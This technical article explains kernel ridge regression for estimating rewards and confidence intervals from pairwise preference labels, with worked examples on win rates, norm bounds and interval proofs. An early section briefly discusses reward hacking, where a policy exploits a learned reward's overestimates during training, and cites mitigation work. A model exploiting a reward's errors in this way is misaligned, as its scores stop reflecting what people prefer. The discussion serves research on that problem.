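# Kernel ridge regression for learning rewards from preferences, with confidence bounds

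## Learning rewards from comparisons

Learning rewards from preferences means estimating how good each option is from records of which of two options a person chose. People often find it easier to compare two things than to score either one, so comparisons are used in search engines, drug testing, restaurant recommendation and, above all in recent years, language model training. Kernel ridge regression is a long-established method for fitting a smooth function to noisy data. Applied to preference data, it estimates how good every option is, including options nobody has judged, and measures how uncertain each estimate is.

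*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) takes an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgements on the answers of several language models. Someone asked, "Do you know who the South African president is?" One model, Flan-T5-XXL, named Jacob Zuma. Another, GPT-4, named his successor, Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions change and suggested checking a recent source. The person preferred the second answer. A preference label records this choice as 1 if the person preferred the first option and 0 otherwise.

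The label doesn't include the person's reason, which may have been the correct name, the advice to check, or just the fuller reply. Only many more choices over many more questions can separate these. The system tries to recover a reward function r from such choices. This function gives each option an unobserved score, and we assume these scores drive the preferences. Below, x stands for one option, which for a language model is a question together with one answer to it.

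A score alone doesn't show how much evidence supports it, which matters when someone acts on it. Labels also cost money. *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration* (Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues, 2023) notes that OpenAI's 2022 project to align GPT-3 employed 40 labelers and used more than 100,000 labelled examples. Expert labels in medicine or science cost even more. An interval around each estimate helps in choosing the next comparison to label, because comparing two options whose rewards are already known precisely adds little information.

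The other reason for wanting an interval is that a system that picks the highest score tends to pick an overestimate. Suppose a hundred answers are equally good and each estimate has an independent error with standard deviation 1. The highest score will then be, on average, about 2.5 above the truth. Liu and colleagues warn that a policy (the rule by which a system chooses its answers) can exploit the weaknesses of a learned reward in this way when training pushes it towards ever higher scores. Experiments in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) support this indirectly. A stronger penalty for moving away from the original model lowered the learned reward, yet the model's answers won more of their comparisons. A ceiling on the reward had a similar effect, but a ceiling cuts off well-supported high scores as well as those caused by error. A system that ranks options by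 the lower end of an interval can pass over a high score based on little data and keep one based on a lot.

### From rewards to choice probabilities

People are not perfectly consistent, so a reward function can at best fix the probability of a choice. The link function ρ does this. It is an increasing curve that turns a difference in reward into a probability of being preferred:

P(x preferred to x′) = ρ(r(x) − r(x′)).

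When the rewards are equal, the probability is one half. ρ is usually the logistic curve, ρ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns the formula into the Bradley–Terry model from 1952. That model can be derived by giving each option a positive strength p and letting it beat a rival of strength p′ with probability p/(p + p′). Substituting p = e^r and p′ = e^(r′), then dividing the numerator and denominator by e^r, gives ρ(r − r′). An option with a reward advantage of 1 then wins 73% of the time, and one with an advantage of 2 wins 88% of the time.

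Stanford's *Glossary* to its book on learning from human preferences explains the model in more psychological terms. In each comparison, the person perceives each option's reward plus fresh random noise, and picks the option with the larger sum. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the result is exactly the Bradley–Terry model. Gaussian noise produces an older model, proposed by Thurstone in 1927, that behaves much the same in most applications.

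The formula depends only on reward differences, so adding a constant c to every reward doesn't change its predictions: (r(x) + c) − (r(x′) + c) = r(x) − r(x′). For example, rewards of 1 and 3 predict the same choices as rewards of 101 and 103, so no number of labels can show which pair is right. Labels do determine the scale of the rewards for a given link function, because doubling every reward makes choices more predictable.

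With language models the ambiguity goes further, because people compare answers to the same question. Adding a different constant to the rewards for each question would fit the labels equally well, so the labels alone don't establish that an answer about South African politics is better than some answer to a request for a poem. This doesn't affect the choice among answers to one question. Pásztor, Kassraie and Krause (2024) observe in *Bandits with Preference Feedback* that the missing constant doesn't change which option is best, and they remove the ambiguity by requiring rewards to average to zero over the options. An interval for r(x) by itself is meaningful only under some such convention, which isn't needed for an interval for the difference in reward between two answers to the same question.

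### Why large differences are hard to measure

The logistic curve is steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends. Its slope at a reward difference z is ρ(z)(1 − ρ(z)) = 1/(e^z + 2 + e^(−z)). For a choice with probability p, this slope is p(1 − p), which is also the statistical information that one comparison provides about the reward difference. Comparisons therefore provide little information where the curve is nearly flat. The last column of the table gives roughly how many times people would have to compare one pair of options to measure their reward difference with a standard error of 0.5.

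| Difference in reward | Better option wins | One divided by the slope | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4 | 16 |
| 2 | 88% | 9.5 | 38 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 150 | 600 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,028 | 88,000 |

An option whose reward is 9 lower than its rival's wins about one in 8,100 comparisons, and one whose reward is 10 lower wins about one in 22,000. With a few hundred labels, the two cases almost always look identical because the lower-reward option loses every comparison.

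Theorists summarise the problem in one number, the curvature constant κ, which is one divided by the smallest slope of the link function over the reward differences that can occur. If rewards range over [−5, 5], differences go up to 10, and

κ = e^10 + 2 + e^(−10) ≈ 22,028.

For rewards in [−1, 1], κ would be 9.5. The constant matters because it limits how large an error in reward can result from an error in probability. If two possible differences in reward give choice probabilities that are ε apart, the differences are at most κε apart. Near the middle of the curve, an error of a tenth of a percentage point in the probability shifts the difference in reward by 0.004. With κ at 22,028, the bound on the shift is 22, which is more than the whole span from −10 to 10, so the bound gives no information about the difference.

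Ranking an answer above a much worse one does not require knowing whether their rewards differ by 9 or by 10, but a guarantee that covers all pairs must also cover the flat part of the curve, where those gaps give almost the same win probability. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) points out that near-certain wins are common in practice, which under Bradley–Terry implies a wide range of rewards. Earlier guarantees for algorithms that explore by requesting preferences grew exponentially with that range and soon became vacuous. Some researchers had conjectured that this was unavoidable, but the paper refutes the conjecture with an algorithm whose guarantee does not grow exponentially. The exponential growth therefore depends on which comparisons a system requests and how it analyses them, rather than on preference data as such. Other things equal,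 a comparison between options of similar quality is far more informative than one with a near-certain winner.

### Kernels and the norm bound

Labels cover a small share of the options, so the system has to estimate rewards for the rest. Kernel methods do this by assuming that similar options have similar rewards. A kernel is a function k(x, x′) that measures how similar two options are. It must be symmetric, and for any options x_1, …, x_n and any numbers c_1, …, c_n, the sum of c_i c_j k(x_i, x_j) over all i and j must not be negative. For text, x is usually an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes from the words. In one experiment, Pásztor and colleagues represent each of 275 restaurants by 32 numbers that summarise its reviews.

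Two common kernels are the linear kernel and the squared exponential kernel. The linear kernel, k(x, x′) = x·x′, generates functions of the form r(x) = w·x, a weighted sum of the coordinates. Reward models for language models often end in a weighted sum of the model's internal features. LLaMA 7B, a mid-sized open model, has 4,096 of these features, and learning with more flexible kernels is very difficult in that many dimensions. The squared exponential kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2h²), equals 1 for identical options and falls to 0.61 at distance h and to 0.01 at distance 3h. Its functions have derivatives of every order, which is a strong assumption about human preferences.

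The Matérn kernels relax this through a smoothness parameter ν. At ν = 1/2 the kernel is exp(−‖x − x′‖/h), which has a sharp peak where the two options coincide. As ν goes to infinity, the kernel approaches the squared exponential. Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* that, on inputs with d coordinates, the functions the kernel generates have square-integrable derivatives up to order ν + d/2, when that is a whole number. Smaller values of ν therefore allow rougher reward functions.

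The reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) of a kernel k consists of all finite sums f(x) = Σ a_i k(x, z_i) and their limits. Each term in a sum is a copy of the kernel placed at an option z_i and multiplied by a weight a_i. Every function f in the RKHS has a norm ‖f‖, which grows with both the size and the roughness of the function. For a finite sum, ‖f‖² = Σ a_i a_j k(z_i, z_j), summed over all i and j.

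Two curves can pass through the same row of gently rising dots on a graph, one bending no more than it has to and the other swinging far up and down between dots. Both fit the data perfectly, but the smooth curve has a small norm and the wiggly one a large norm. For example, if two answers have similarity 0.9, with k(x, x) = 1 for each, a reward function can equal 1 at both with a norm of only 1.03, but it needs a norm of at least 4.47 to equal 1 at one and −1 at the other.

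Kernel methods with guarantees therefore assume that the true reward function has a norm of at most B, written ‖r‖ ≤ B. If B is 3, the reward cannot swing from 1 to −1 between those two answers, and a label on one restricts the reward of the other. Without a bound, the curve could rise arbitrarily high between two dots, so no finite interval for an unjudged option would be guaranteed to contain its reward. Mehta and colleagues take B as known. In practice somebody has to supply it, and Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, concede that it can be difficult to find a value large enough to be a true bound and small enough to be useful.

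A generous guess is also expensive. When k(x, x) ≤ 1, a function with norm at most B takes values only between −B and B, so a norm bound of 5 confines rewards to [−5, 5], the range that gave κ ≈ 22,028. Raising B from 5 to 6 for safety's sake multiplies that figure by about 7.4. (For kernels that are never negative, such as the squared exponential, two rewards can differ by at most √2·B. With B = 5 that is about 7.1, and κ comes down to roughly 1,200, but the growth is still exponential.)

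### Credible intervals and confidence intervals

Kernel ridge regression uses n data points to compute an estimate μ_n(x) and a posterior deviation σ_n(x), which is small near options with many labels and large far from them. The interval is μ_n(x) ± β_n σ_n(x), with multiplier β_n. Bayesian and frequentist statisticians can use the same μ_n and σ_n, but they disagree about β_n and about what the interval's probability refers to.

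A Bayesian treats the unknown function as a random draw from a prior, here a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions with the kernel as its covariance. Conditioning on the data gives a credible interval, with β_n = 1.96 for a probability of 95%. Unless the function is a draw from that prior, the interval need not contain it 95% of the time. Kanagawa and colleagues note that for a given kernel, the interval's width depends on where the data lie and not on the values observed there, so a wildly varying function gets the same width as one that barely varies. Tuning the kernel to the observed values can help, but the original prior's guarantee then no longer applies.

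The frequentist interval does not use a prior. Fiedler and colleagues stress that the unknown function is fixed and that the randomness comes only from the noise in the labels. If the same people answered the same questions again, some labels would change and the interval would move, but it would contain the true value in at least 95% of such repetitions. This guarantee holds for every function with norm at most B. It also holds for all x at once, not just for an option chosen in advance, which matters when a system searches thousands of options and acts on the one with the highest score.

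The Bayesian guarantee does not cover functions in the RKHS with norm at most B as a special case. When the RKHS has infinitely many dimensions, as with the squared exponential and Matérn kernels on continuous inputs, a draw from the Gaussian process is with probability one too rough to belong to it. The functions with norm at most B together therefore have prior probability zero, and a credible interval could fail for all of them without contradicting its stated 95%. Kanagawa and colleagues caution against overinterpreting this, since under suitable conditions the draws belong to a slightly larger RKHS of rougher functions, and the two approaches converge to the truth at matching rates.

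The stronger guarantee requires wider intervals. Even with noiseless data, the error at x can be as large as B σ_n(x), so with B = 5 the multiplier must be 5 before any allowance for noise, about two and a half times the Bayesian 1.96. Preference labels add another complication, because ridge regression assumes that each observation equals the unknown function at x plus zero-mean noise. The mean of a preference label is instead ρ(r(x) − r(x′)), which depends on the opponent x′ as much as on x.

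## Turning comparisons into win rates

An option's average preference label depends on its opponents, so a regression on raw comparisons can give the wrong ranking. Suppose three options have rewards 0, 1 and 2. A system compares only the worst with the middle one and the middle one with the best, and records each time whether the weaker option won. Both weaker options win 27% of the time, so a regression on these labels would rate the worst and middle options as equally good.

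Mehta and colleagues avoid this by drawing the opponent at random. The system chooses an option x in any way it likes, then draws x′ uniformly from all the options, and a person compares the two. Over many such comparisons, the label for x averages to

f_r(x) = E_x′[ρ(r(x) − r(x′))],

where E_x′ stands for the average over the random opponent. This is the win rate of x, and f_r also goes by the name of Borda function. It depends on x alone, so ridge regression can estimate it from labels of 0 and 1 as it would estimate any smooth function from noisy measurements. But the win rate is not the reward, and getting from one back to the other can be expensive.

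### Origins of the method

The eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda proposed scoring election candidates by how many rivals each voter ranks below them. In *Sparse Dueling Bandits*, Jamieson, Katariya and colleagues (2015) use the same kind of score for dueling bandits, problems in which a learner repeatedly picks two options and sees only which one wins. They describe a "Borda reduction", which they credit to two papers from 2013. Comparing an option with a uniformly random rival gives a noisy score for that option, so an algorithm built for noisy scores also works on comparisons. The options in their setting form a finite list with no measure of similarity, so the learner has to test every one.

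*Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (González, Dai and colleagues, 2017) extended the averaged win probability to continuous options under the name "soft-Copeland score". The method fits a Gaussian process model to pairs of options, then averages its predicted win probabilities over a sample of opponents. The system can therefore choose both options in a comparison when collecting data, rather than needing random opponents, but the model has no exact solution and has to be approximated.

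In *Zeroth Order Non-convex optimization with Dueling-Choice Bandits*, Xu, Joshi and colleagues (2019) combined random opponents with kernel regression. Their learner can request either a noisy score or a comparison, which is easier to obtain. They gave three reasons for working with win rates instead of fitting the underlying function to the comparisons. First, such a fit has no exact solution. Second, a single model cannot combine the comparisons with the scores, because the two may reflect somewhat different functions. Third, people contradict themselves, for example by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. No reward function can reproduce these preferences, but each option still has a win rate.

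Mehta, Neopane and colleagues (2023), in *Kernelized Offline Contextual Dueling Bandits*, added the context, such as the question that an answer responds to. An option x is then a pair (c, a) of a context c and an action a, and the opponent shares the context:

f_r(c, a) = E_a′[ρ(r(c, a) − r(c, a′))].

Adding a constant to all the rewards for one question doesn't change an answer's win rate, so the win rate has a definite value even though the reward doesn't. But win rates for different questions aren't comparable, because an answer that wins 70% of the time against poor rivals may be worse than one that wins 40% of the time against excellent ones.

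### The label as a noisy observation

Suppose the system has chosen x, perhaps on the basis of everything it has seen so far. It then draws x′ without regard to x or to the past. Given both options, the label y is 1 with probability ρ(r(x) − r(x′)). Averaging over the draw gives

E[y | past, x] = f_r(x).

The noise, defined as η = y − f_r(x), has mean zero whatever happened in earlier rounds. Because y is either 0 or 1, η equals 1 − f_r(x) with probability f_r(x) and −f_r(x) with probability 1 − f_r(x). These two values are always 1 apart.

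That is enough to control large errors. Noise is sub-Gaussian with constant R if E[exp(sη)] ≤ exp(s²R²/2) for every number s, which means that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation R. Hoeffding's lemma states that a zero-mean variable confined to an interval of width w satisfies E[exp(sη)] ≤ exp(s²w²/8). Here w = 1, so R = ½. No property of the link function or the reward entered the argument, and the same R holds for every option. (The intervals also need a norm bound on f_r, which Mehta and colleagues assume separately.)

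The argument depends on how the system draws opponents. If the system redrew opponents that looked unpromising, or if labelers could skip pairs they found silly, the labels would no longer average to f_r(x). The system also cannot reuse a comparison as a label for the opponent, because the opponent's rival was x, which the system chose deliberately rather than drawing at random.

Part of the noise is avoidable in principle. Suppose an option has reward 1 in a pool with rewards 0, 1 and 10. It wins 73% of the time against the first, 50% against a copy of itself and almost never against the third. The variance of its label is 0.242, of which 0.093 comes from the random choice of opponent and the rest from people's inconsistency. The opponent is known for each comparison, but a regression on x alone ignores it and so treats both sources of variance as noise.

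### Same ranking, different scale

Within one context, f_r ranks the options in the same order as r, so the option with the highest win rate also has the highest reward. If r(x) > r(z), then x is more likely than z to beat any given opponent, because ρ is increasing, and therefore x also has a better chance on average.

This agreement depends on the choices coming from a reward function. Jamieson and colleagues give an example without one. Option c beats every other option 51% of the time. Option b beats c 49% of the time and always beats the others. With ten options, none of which faces itself, b has a win rate of 94% and c has a win rate of 51%, even though c beats b more often than it loses. Jamieson and colleagues think b is the better choice, which seems right for options such as T-shirt designs.

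When a reward function exists, win rates preserve the order of the options' rewards but not the distances between them. The table gives win rates under the Bradley–Terry model for two pools of three options, where an option can be drawn as its own opponent.

| Rewards in the pool | Win rate, lowest | Win rate, middle | Win rate, highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 0, 1, 10 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.83 |

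In the first pool, the best option wins 88% of the time against the worst, 73% against the middle one and 50% against itself, which averages to 0.70. In the second pool, the reward gap between the top two options is nine times the gap between the bottom two, but the corresponding gap in win rate is only 2.7 times as large. Raising the top reward from 10 to 20 would add less than 0.0001 to its win rate. The win rates of the two weaker options are also closer than in the first pool, 0.15 apart instead of 0.20, although their rewards are the same. Both are now almost certain to lose to the best option, so the third of their comparisons that are against it don't help to separate them.

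### From win rate back to reward

A system that only has to find the best option can work with win rates throughout. To state how much reward it might be losing, it has to convert. Mehta and colleagues assume for this purpose that there is a constant L₁ such that, for every option x and the best option x* in the same context,

r(x*) − r(x) ≤ L₁ · (f_r(x*) − f_r(x)).

If an option's win rate is within 0.01 of the best, its reward is within 0.01·L₁ of the best. The smallest L₁ that works is 4.9 for the pool with rewards 0, 1 and 2, and 21.3 for the pool with rewards 0, 1 and 10.

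How large L₁ can get follows from subtracting the two win rates:

f_r(x*) − f_r(x) = E_x′[ρ(r(x*) − r(x′)) − ρ(r(x) − r(x′))].

For each opponent, the expression in brackets is the increase in the link function over an interval of length r(x*) − r(x). By the mean value theorem, this increase equals the interval's length times the slope at some point within it. That point lies in the range of possible reward differences, where the slope is at least 1/κ. The average over opponents is therefore at least (r(x*) − r(x))/κ, so L₁ = κ always works.

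In the second pool, κ is about 22,000, roughly a thousand times the 21.3 needed for that pool. Other pools require an L₁ much closer to κ. Suppose a question has a million answers, one with reward 5, one with reward 4 and the rest with reward −5. Against a typical opponent, the best answer wins 99.995% of the time and the runner-up 99.988%. Their win rates differ by about 0.00008, so L₁ has to be at least 12,700. As the runner-up's reward moves closer to 5 and the number of bad answers grows, L₁ approaches κ. The bound then allows an answer within 0.01 of the best win rate to be 220 units of reward worse, even though rewards span only 10.

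The derivation needs a lower bound on the link function's slope. Mehta and colleagues remark that, for a Lipschitz continuous link function, a Lipschitz constant of at least 1/L₁ is sufficient, but a Lipschitz constant is an upper bound on the slope, so their remark makes the condition look milder than it is. The logistic curve's slope never exceeds ¼, so by their remark, L₁ = 4 would work for any rewards. With rewards 0, 1 and 10, the top two win rates would then have to differ by at least 9/4, which is impossible because two probabilities can differ by at most 1.

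Xu and colleagues state the condition correctly. They require the change in probability, divided by the change in reward difference, to lie between 1/L₁ and a second constant L₂. The logistic curve cannot satisfy this over the whole number line because its slope tends to zero, but they note that the usual link functions satisfy it when the underlying function is bounded. A norm bound on r ensures this boundedness.

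The slip does not invalidate the theorem of Mehta and colleagues, which takes L₁ as given. However, its bound on the lost reward is proportional to L₁, which looks like an ordinary constant but can grow exponentially with the range of rewards. Xu and colleagues prove that comparisons alone can find the best option at the same rate as direct scores, but their proof absorbs L₁ into an unspecified constant. With a wide range of rewards, two methods with the same rate could differ by a factor of thousands.

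### The cost of random opponents

Suppose the goal is to distinguish the best answer in the pool of a million from the runner-up by a margin of two standard errors. Comparing the two directly would take about 15 labels, since the better one wins 73% of the time. With random opponents, each of the two answers would need about 110,000 comparisons. Even that figure relies on labels varying little when an answer nearly always wins. An analysis using only R = ½ would require more than 300 million comparisons for each answer.

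In their workshop paper, Mehta and colleagues call the Borda function "a blunt tool" and the random opponents somewhat wasteful, since the system could have chosen both sides of the comparison. The problem is worse for language models, because a uniformly drawn sequence of words is almost certainly gibberish. Any sensible answer beats gibberish, so all sensible answers have win rates close to 1.

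Theory on finite lists of options supports the same conclusion. *Adversarial Dueling Bandits* (2020) observes that the option with the highest win rate may be determined solely by comparisons with poor options. It studies regret, the total loss from not choosing the best option, when win probabilities may change from round to round. Over T rounds, the best achievable regret grows like T^(2/3), compared with √T for a learner that receives scores. Ignoring constants, that is 10,000 versus 1,000 over a million rounds.

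Jamieson and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about the win probabilities, any method of finding the option with the highest win rate needs a number of comparisons proportional to the sum of 1/(gap in win rate)² over the other options. Random opponents already achieve this up to logarithmic factors. But structure in the win probabilities can reduce the number needed. In one of their examples, with n options, the two leading options differ only in how they fare against a few rivals. A method that uses this pattern, without being told which option is which, needs about n log n comparisons, while random opponents need about n². The Bradley–Terry model is a much stronger assumption than that. If it holds, every comparison is informative about the same reward function, and the system can concentrate on close contests. Using random opponents gives up this advantage, but the argument for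 it hardly depends on the link function.

Weak opponents also hurt training in practice. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* reports an experiment that trains a language model over several rounds on preference labels for pairs of answers. In one version both answers came from the current model, and in the other the second answer came from the original, weaker model. After the second round, both versions beat the original model 87% of the time, but the average reward was −3.35 for the first version and −4.09 for the second. In the third round, the distribution of rewards barely changed in the version with weak opponents, because the model had already learned to beat the original and learned little from further wins.

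### Choosing where opponents come from

Uniform draws are not essential. Mehta and colleagues define a generalised win rate in which the opponent comes from a proposal distribution π, a chosen rule for generating actions in each context:

f_r^π(c, a) = E_a′∼π(c)[ρ(r(c, a) − r(c, a′))].

Setting π to the uniform distribution recovers the original win rate. By the earlier arguments, labels have mean f_r^π as long as each opponent is a fresh draw from π, and the noise still has R = ½. The ranking also still agrees with the reward, because every action in a context faces the same distribution of opponents. For a language model, the natural choice of π is the model after its initial fine-tuning, since it produces meaningful answers.

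In the pool of a million answers, suppose π picks each of the two good answers with probability 1/2. Their win rates become 0.62 and 0.38, and about 36 comparisons for each are enough to tell them apart, down from 110,000. The constant L₁ falls from 12,700 to about 16. This π separates bad answers from one another poorly, since they all lose nearly every time, but that does no harm here because the condition on L₁ concerns only the distance to the best option.

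This example assumes that somebody already knows which answers are good, but a weaker requirement is enough. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* proves that if an option's reward exceeds its opponent's by at most 1, its shortfall in reward relative to the best option is at most 20·R_max times its shortfall in win probability, where R_max is the width of the reward range. For a range of 10, the factor is 200 instead of 22,000. The bound holds because the best option is at least as good as the opponent, so its reward difference from the opponent is at least zero, while the other option's difference is at most 1. The interval between these differences therefore always touches the steep part of the link function.

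The algorithm in that paper doesn't have sufficiently good opponents at the start, so it improves them in stages. It keeps the source of opponents fixed during each stage, then replaces it with the policy learned in that stage, and repeats this about R_max times. While the opponents are still poor, each stage improves on them by at least a roughly constant amount of reward. The number of labels needed grows with the seventh power of R_max, whereas with a bound on reward proportional to κ, it grows with κ². For a range of 10, ignoring all other factors, that is ten million labels compared with 490 million.

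Keeping π fixed within a stage matters for ridge regression as well. If the opponents improve while the system is still collecting labels, the same answer wins less often in later rounds, and the regression averages over two different functions. A system that changes π has to discard the old labels or use a method that accounts for which opponent each answer faced.

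## The ridge estimate and its interval for data fixed in advance

When the source of opponents stays fixed, each preference label equals the chosen option's win rate plus independent noise, so ridge regression can estimate the win rate from the labels. Suppose people have made n comparisons, and in comparison i the system chose option x_i and the label was y_i. Subtracting ½ from every label turns a win into w_i = ½ and a loss into w_i = −½. The regression then estimates f(x) = f_r(x) − ½, and adding ½ to its output gives the estimated win rate.

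Mehta and colleagues use the raw labels of 0 and 1 instead. Ridge regression pulls its estimates towards zero where data are scarce, so an option unlike any that people have judged gets an estimated win rate near 0 with raw labels and near ½ with centred labels. The average win rate is also ½ when options and opponents come from the same pool.

Centring also changes the meaning of the norm bound B, which now limits the norm of f rather than that of the raw win rate. If all options were equally good, f would be zero everywhere and any B would be valid. The raw win rate would be the constant ½, and no B would be large enough for it, because on a continuous range of options the RKHS of the squared exponential kernel contains no constant function except zero.

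### The penalised least-squares problem

Kernel ridge regression looks through all functions g in the RKHS for the one that minimises

Σ_i (g(x_i) − w_i)² + λ‖g‖².

The sum measures how badly g fits the labels, and λ‖g‖² penalises roughness. If λ were tiny and the kernel flexible, g would pass almost exactly through the labels, including those where somebody clicked the wrong button.

An RKHS can have infinitely many dimensions, but this problem has only n unknowns. This follows from the reproducing property, ⟨g, k(·, x)⟩ = g(x), where ⟨·, ·⟩ is the RKHS inner product. Any g is the sum of a linear combination of k(·, x_1), …, k(·, x_n) and a remainder orthogonal to all of them. By the reproducing property, the remainder is zero at every x_i, so it adds to the norm without affecting the fit. The best g therefore has no remainder, and g(x) = Σ a_i k(x, x_i) for some weights a_i.

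Let K_n be the matrix of similarities k(x_i, x_j), and let k_n(x) be the column of similarities between x and each x_i. The values of g at the data points are K_n a, and ‖g‖² = aᵀK_n a. The problem becomes to minimise

‖K_n a − w‖² + λ aᵀK_n a.

Half the gradient is K_n((K_n + λI)a − w), which is zero when a = (K_n + λI)⁻¹w. The inverse exists because K_n has no negative eigenvalues and λ is positive. The objective is convex, so this is a minimum, and the estimate is

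μ_n(x) = k_n(x)ᵀ(K_n + λI)⁻¹w.

Papers write the penalty differently. Vakili, Bouziani and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Order Simple Regret for Gaussian Process Bandits*, write λ² for what is λ here. Kayal, Vakili and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback*, put λ/2 in the objective but λ in the solution, although minimising that objective would give a solution with λ/2.

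The estimate is a weighted sum of the labels, Σ z_i(x) w_i, with weights z(x) = (K_n + λI)⁻¹k_n(x). These weights depend on which options people judged but not on what they answered. If all n labels are for the same option and k(x, x) = 1, each weight is 1/(n + λ), so the estimate is the average label multiplied by n/(n + λ). With λ = 0.25, one win moves the estimated win rate from 0.5 to 0.9, and ten wins in a row move it to 0.99.

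### The posterior deviation

The same matrix gives the posterior deviation:

σ_n²(x) = k(x, x) − k_n(x)ᵀ(K_n + λI)⁻¹k_n(x).

With no data, σ²(x) is k(x, x), and each label lowers it or leaves it unchanged. If all n labels are for x and k(x, x) = 1, then σ²(x) = λ/(n + λ).

Both formulas also follow from a Bayesian calculation. Suppose f were a draw from a Gaussian process with covariance k, and each label had independent Gaussian noise with variance λ. Then f(x) and the labels would be jointly Gaussian. The labels would have covariance matrix K_n + λI, and their covariances with f(x) would be k_n(x). Conditioning f(x) on the labels gives a posterior mean of μ_n(x) and a posterior variance of σ_n²(x).

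*Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression* (Hu and Simchi-Levi, 2026) uses the Gaussian process only as a surrogate and doesn't require Gaussian noise. Preference labels have just two values, so their noise is not Gaussian. Its variance is f_r(x)(1 − f_r(x)), which is at most ¼, so λ = 0.25 corresponds to the noisiest possible labels. The examples below use that value unless they vary λ.

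Because σ_n doesn't depend on the label values, someone planning a study can compute it for every option before collecting any answers, and use it to compare sets of questions.

Solving for the weights takes time proportional to n³, so doubling the number of labels multiplies the time by eight. Memory can run out sooner, since with 100,000 labels K_n has ten billion entries and takes up about 80 gigabytes at double precision. When options have repeated labels, the system can replace each option's labels with their average and, in that option's entry, divide λ by the number of labels averaged. Time and memory then depend on the number of distinct options. *Supervised Kernel Thinning* (2024) compresses the data into a smaller representative set, which gives a quadratic speed-up in both training and prediction. It proves that this is statistically more efficient than keeping a random subset.

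### Two labels worked by hand

The options lie on a line, and the kernel is the squared exponential with length-scale h = 0.5. Option 0 won its only comparison and option 1 lost its only comparison, so w = (½, −½). Their similarity is exp(−1/0.5) = e^(−2) ≈ 0.135. The matrix K_n + λI has 1.25 on its diagonal and 0.135 off it.

Since the two labels are opposite, so are the two weights in a. The first row of (K_n + λI)a = w becomes 1.25a₁ − 0.135a₁ = ½, which gives a₁ = 0.449 and a₂ = −0.449. The estimated win rate at option 0 is then

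0.5 + 0.449 × 1 − 0.449 × 0.135 ≈ 0.89.

At the midpoint, both similarities are e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.607, so the win and the loss cancel and the estimate is 0.5. Both entries of z are 0.607/(1.25 + 0.135) ≈ 0.438, so σ_n² = 1 − 2 × 0.607 × 0.438 ≈ 0.47 and σ_n ≈ 0.68.

| Option | Estimated win rate | σ_n |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (won) | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| 1 (lost) | 0.11 | 0.45 |
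| 2 | 0.44 | 0.99 |

The estimate is 0.5 at the midpoint because the two neighbouring data points conflict. Far out on the line, it is also close to 0.5, but because there are no data nearby. The posterior deviation distinguishes the two cases: it is 0.68 at the midpoint and nearly 1 far out. With raw labels, the same data would give an estimated win rate of 0.44 at the midpoint and −0.01 at option 2.

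### Why the interval is valid

The proof needs data fixed in advance, meaning that the choice of x_1, …, x_n does not depend on the noise in the labels. The data can be a list drawn up beforehand or a random sample. A system can also choose its options one at a time, provided that it uses only σ_n to choose them. The Maximum Variance Reduction algorithm of Vakili and colleagues does this by always picking the option with the largest σ_n. Kayal, Vakili and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity in Reward-Free Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning*, also pick the most uncertain point at each step, and they attribute the inflated intervals of an earlier method to its adaptively collected samples.

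With η_i for the noise in label i, the error of the estimate splits into two parts:

f(x) − μ_n(x) = [f(x) − Σ z_i f(x_i)] − Σ z_i η_i.

The bracket is the bias, the error that would remain if every label were noiseless. By the reproducing property, it equals the inner product of f with the function

d = k(·, x) − Σ z_i k(·, x_i),

which is what remains of the kernel copy at x after subtracting the weighted copies at the data points. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the bias is at most ‖f‖·‖d‖ ≤ B‖d‖. Expanding the square gives

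‖d‖² = k(x, x) − 2zᵀk_n(x) + zᵀK_n z.

The weights satisfy (K_n + λI)z = k_n(x), so zᵀK_n z = zᵀk_n(x) − λ‖z‖². Substituting this and rearranging gives the identity at the centre of the proof:

σ_n²(x) = ‖d‖² + λ‖z‖².

So σ_n² can be interpreted without a prior, as the square of the largest possible bias for a function of norm 1 plus λ times the sum of the squared weights on the labels. In the two-label example, σ_n² is 0.20 at option 0, with 0.04 from bias and 0.16 from noise. At the midpoint it is 0.47, with 0.37 from bias and 0.10 from noise. More labels on option 0 would reduce the uncertainty there much more than at the midpoint.

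Both terms in the identity are non-negative. The bias is therefore at most Bσ_n(x), and ‖z‖ is at most σ_n(x)/√λ.

For the noise, recall that each η_i has mean zero and is sub-Gaussian with constant R = ½. The noise terms are independent, and with fixed data the weights do not depend on them. For every number s, the expectation of a product of independent factors is the product of their expectations, so

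E[exp(s Σ z_i η_i)] = Π E[exp(s z_i η_i)] ≤ exp(s²R²‖z‖²/2).

The weighted noise is thus sub-Gaussian with constant R‖z‖, which is at most Rσ_n(x)/√λ. A sub-Gaussian variable with constant c exceeds c√(2 log(2/δ)) in absolute value with probability at most δ, where log is the natural logarithm. Adding the bias gives an interval that contains f(x) with probability at least 1 − δ:

|f(x) − μ_n(x)| ≤ β σ_n(x), where β = B + (R/√λ)√(2 log(2/δ)).

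Vakili and colleagues prove the upper and lower limits separately, each with log(1/δ). In a two-sided interval, each limit is allowed failure probability δ/2, so log(1/δ) becomes log(2/δ). They also assume that all noise terms have the same distribution. Preference labels violate this assumption, because labels vary less for an option that nearly always wins than for one that wins half the time. The proof still holds, because it requires only that the noise terms are independent and share the same R.

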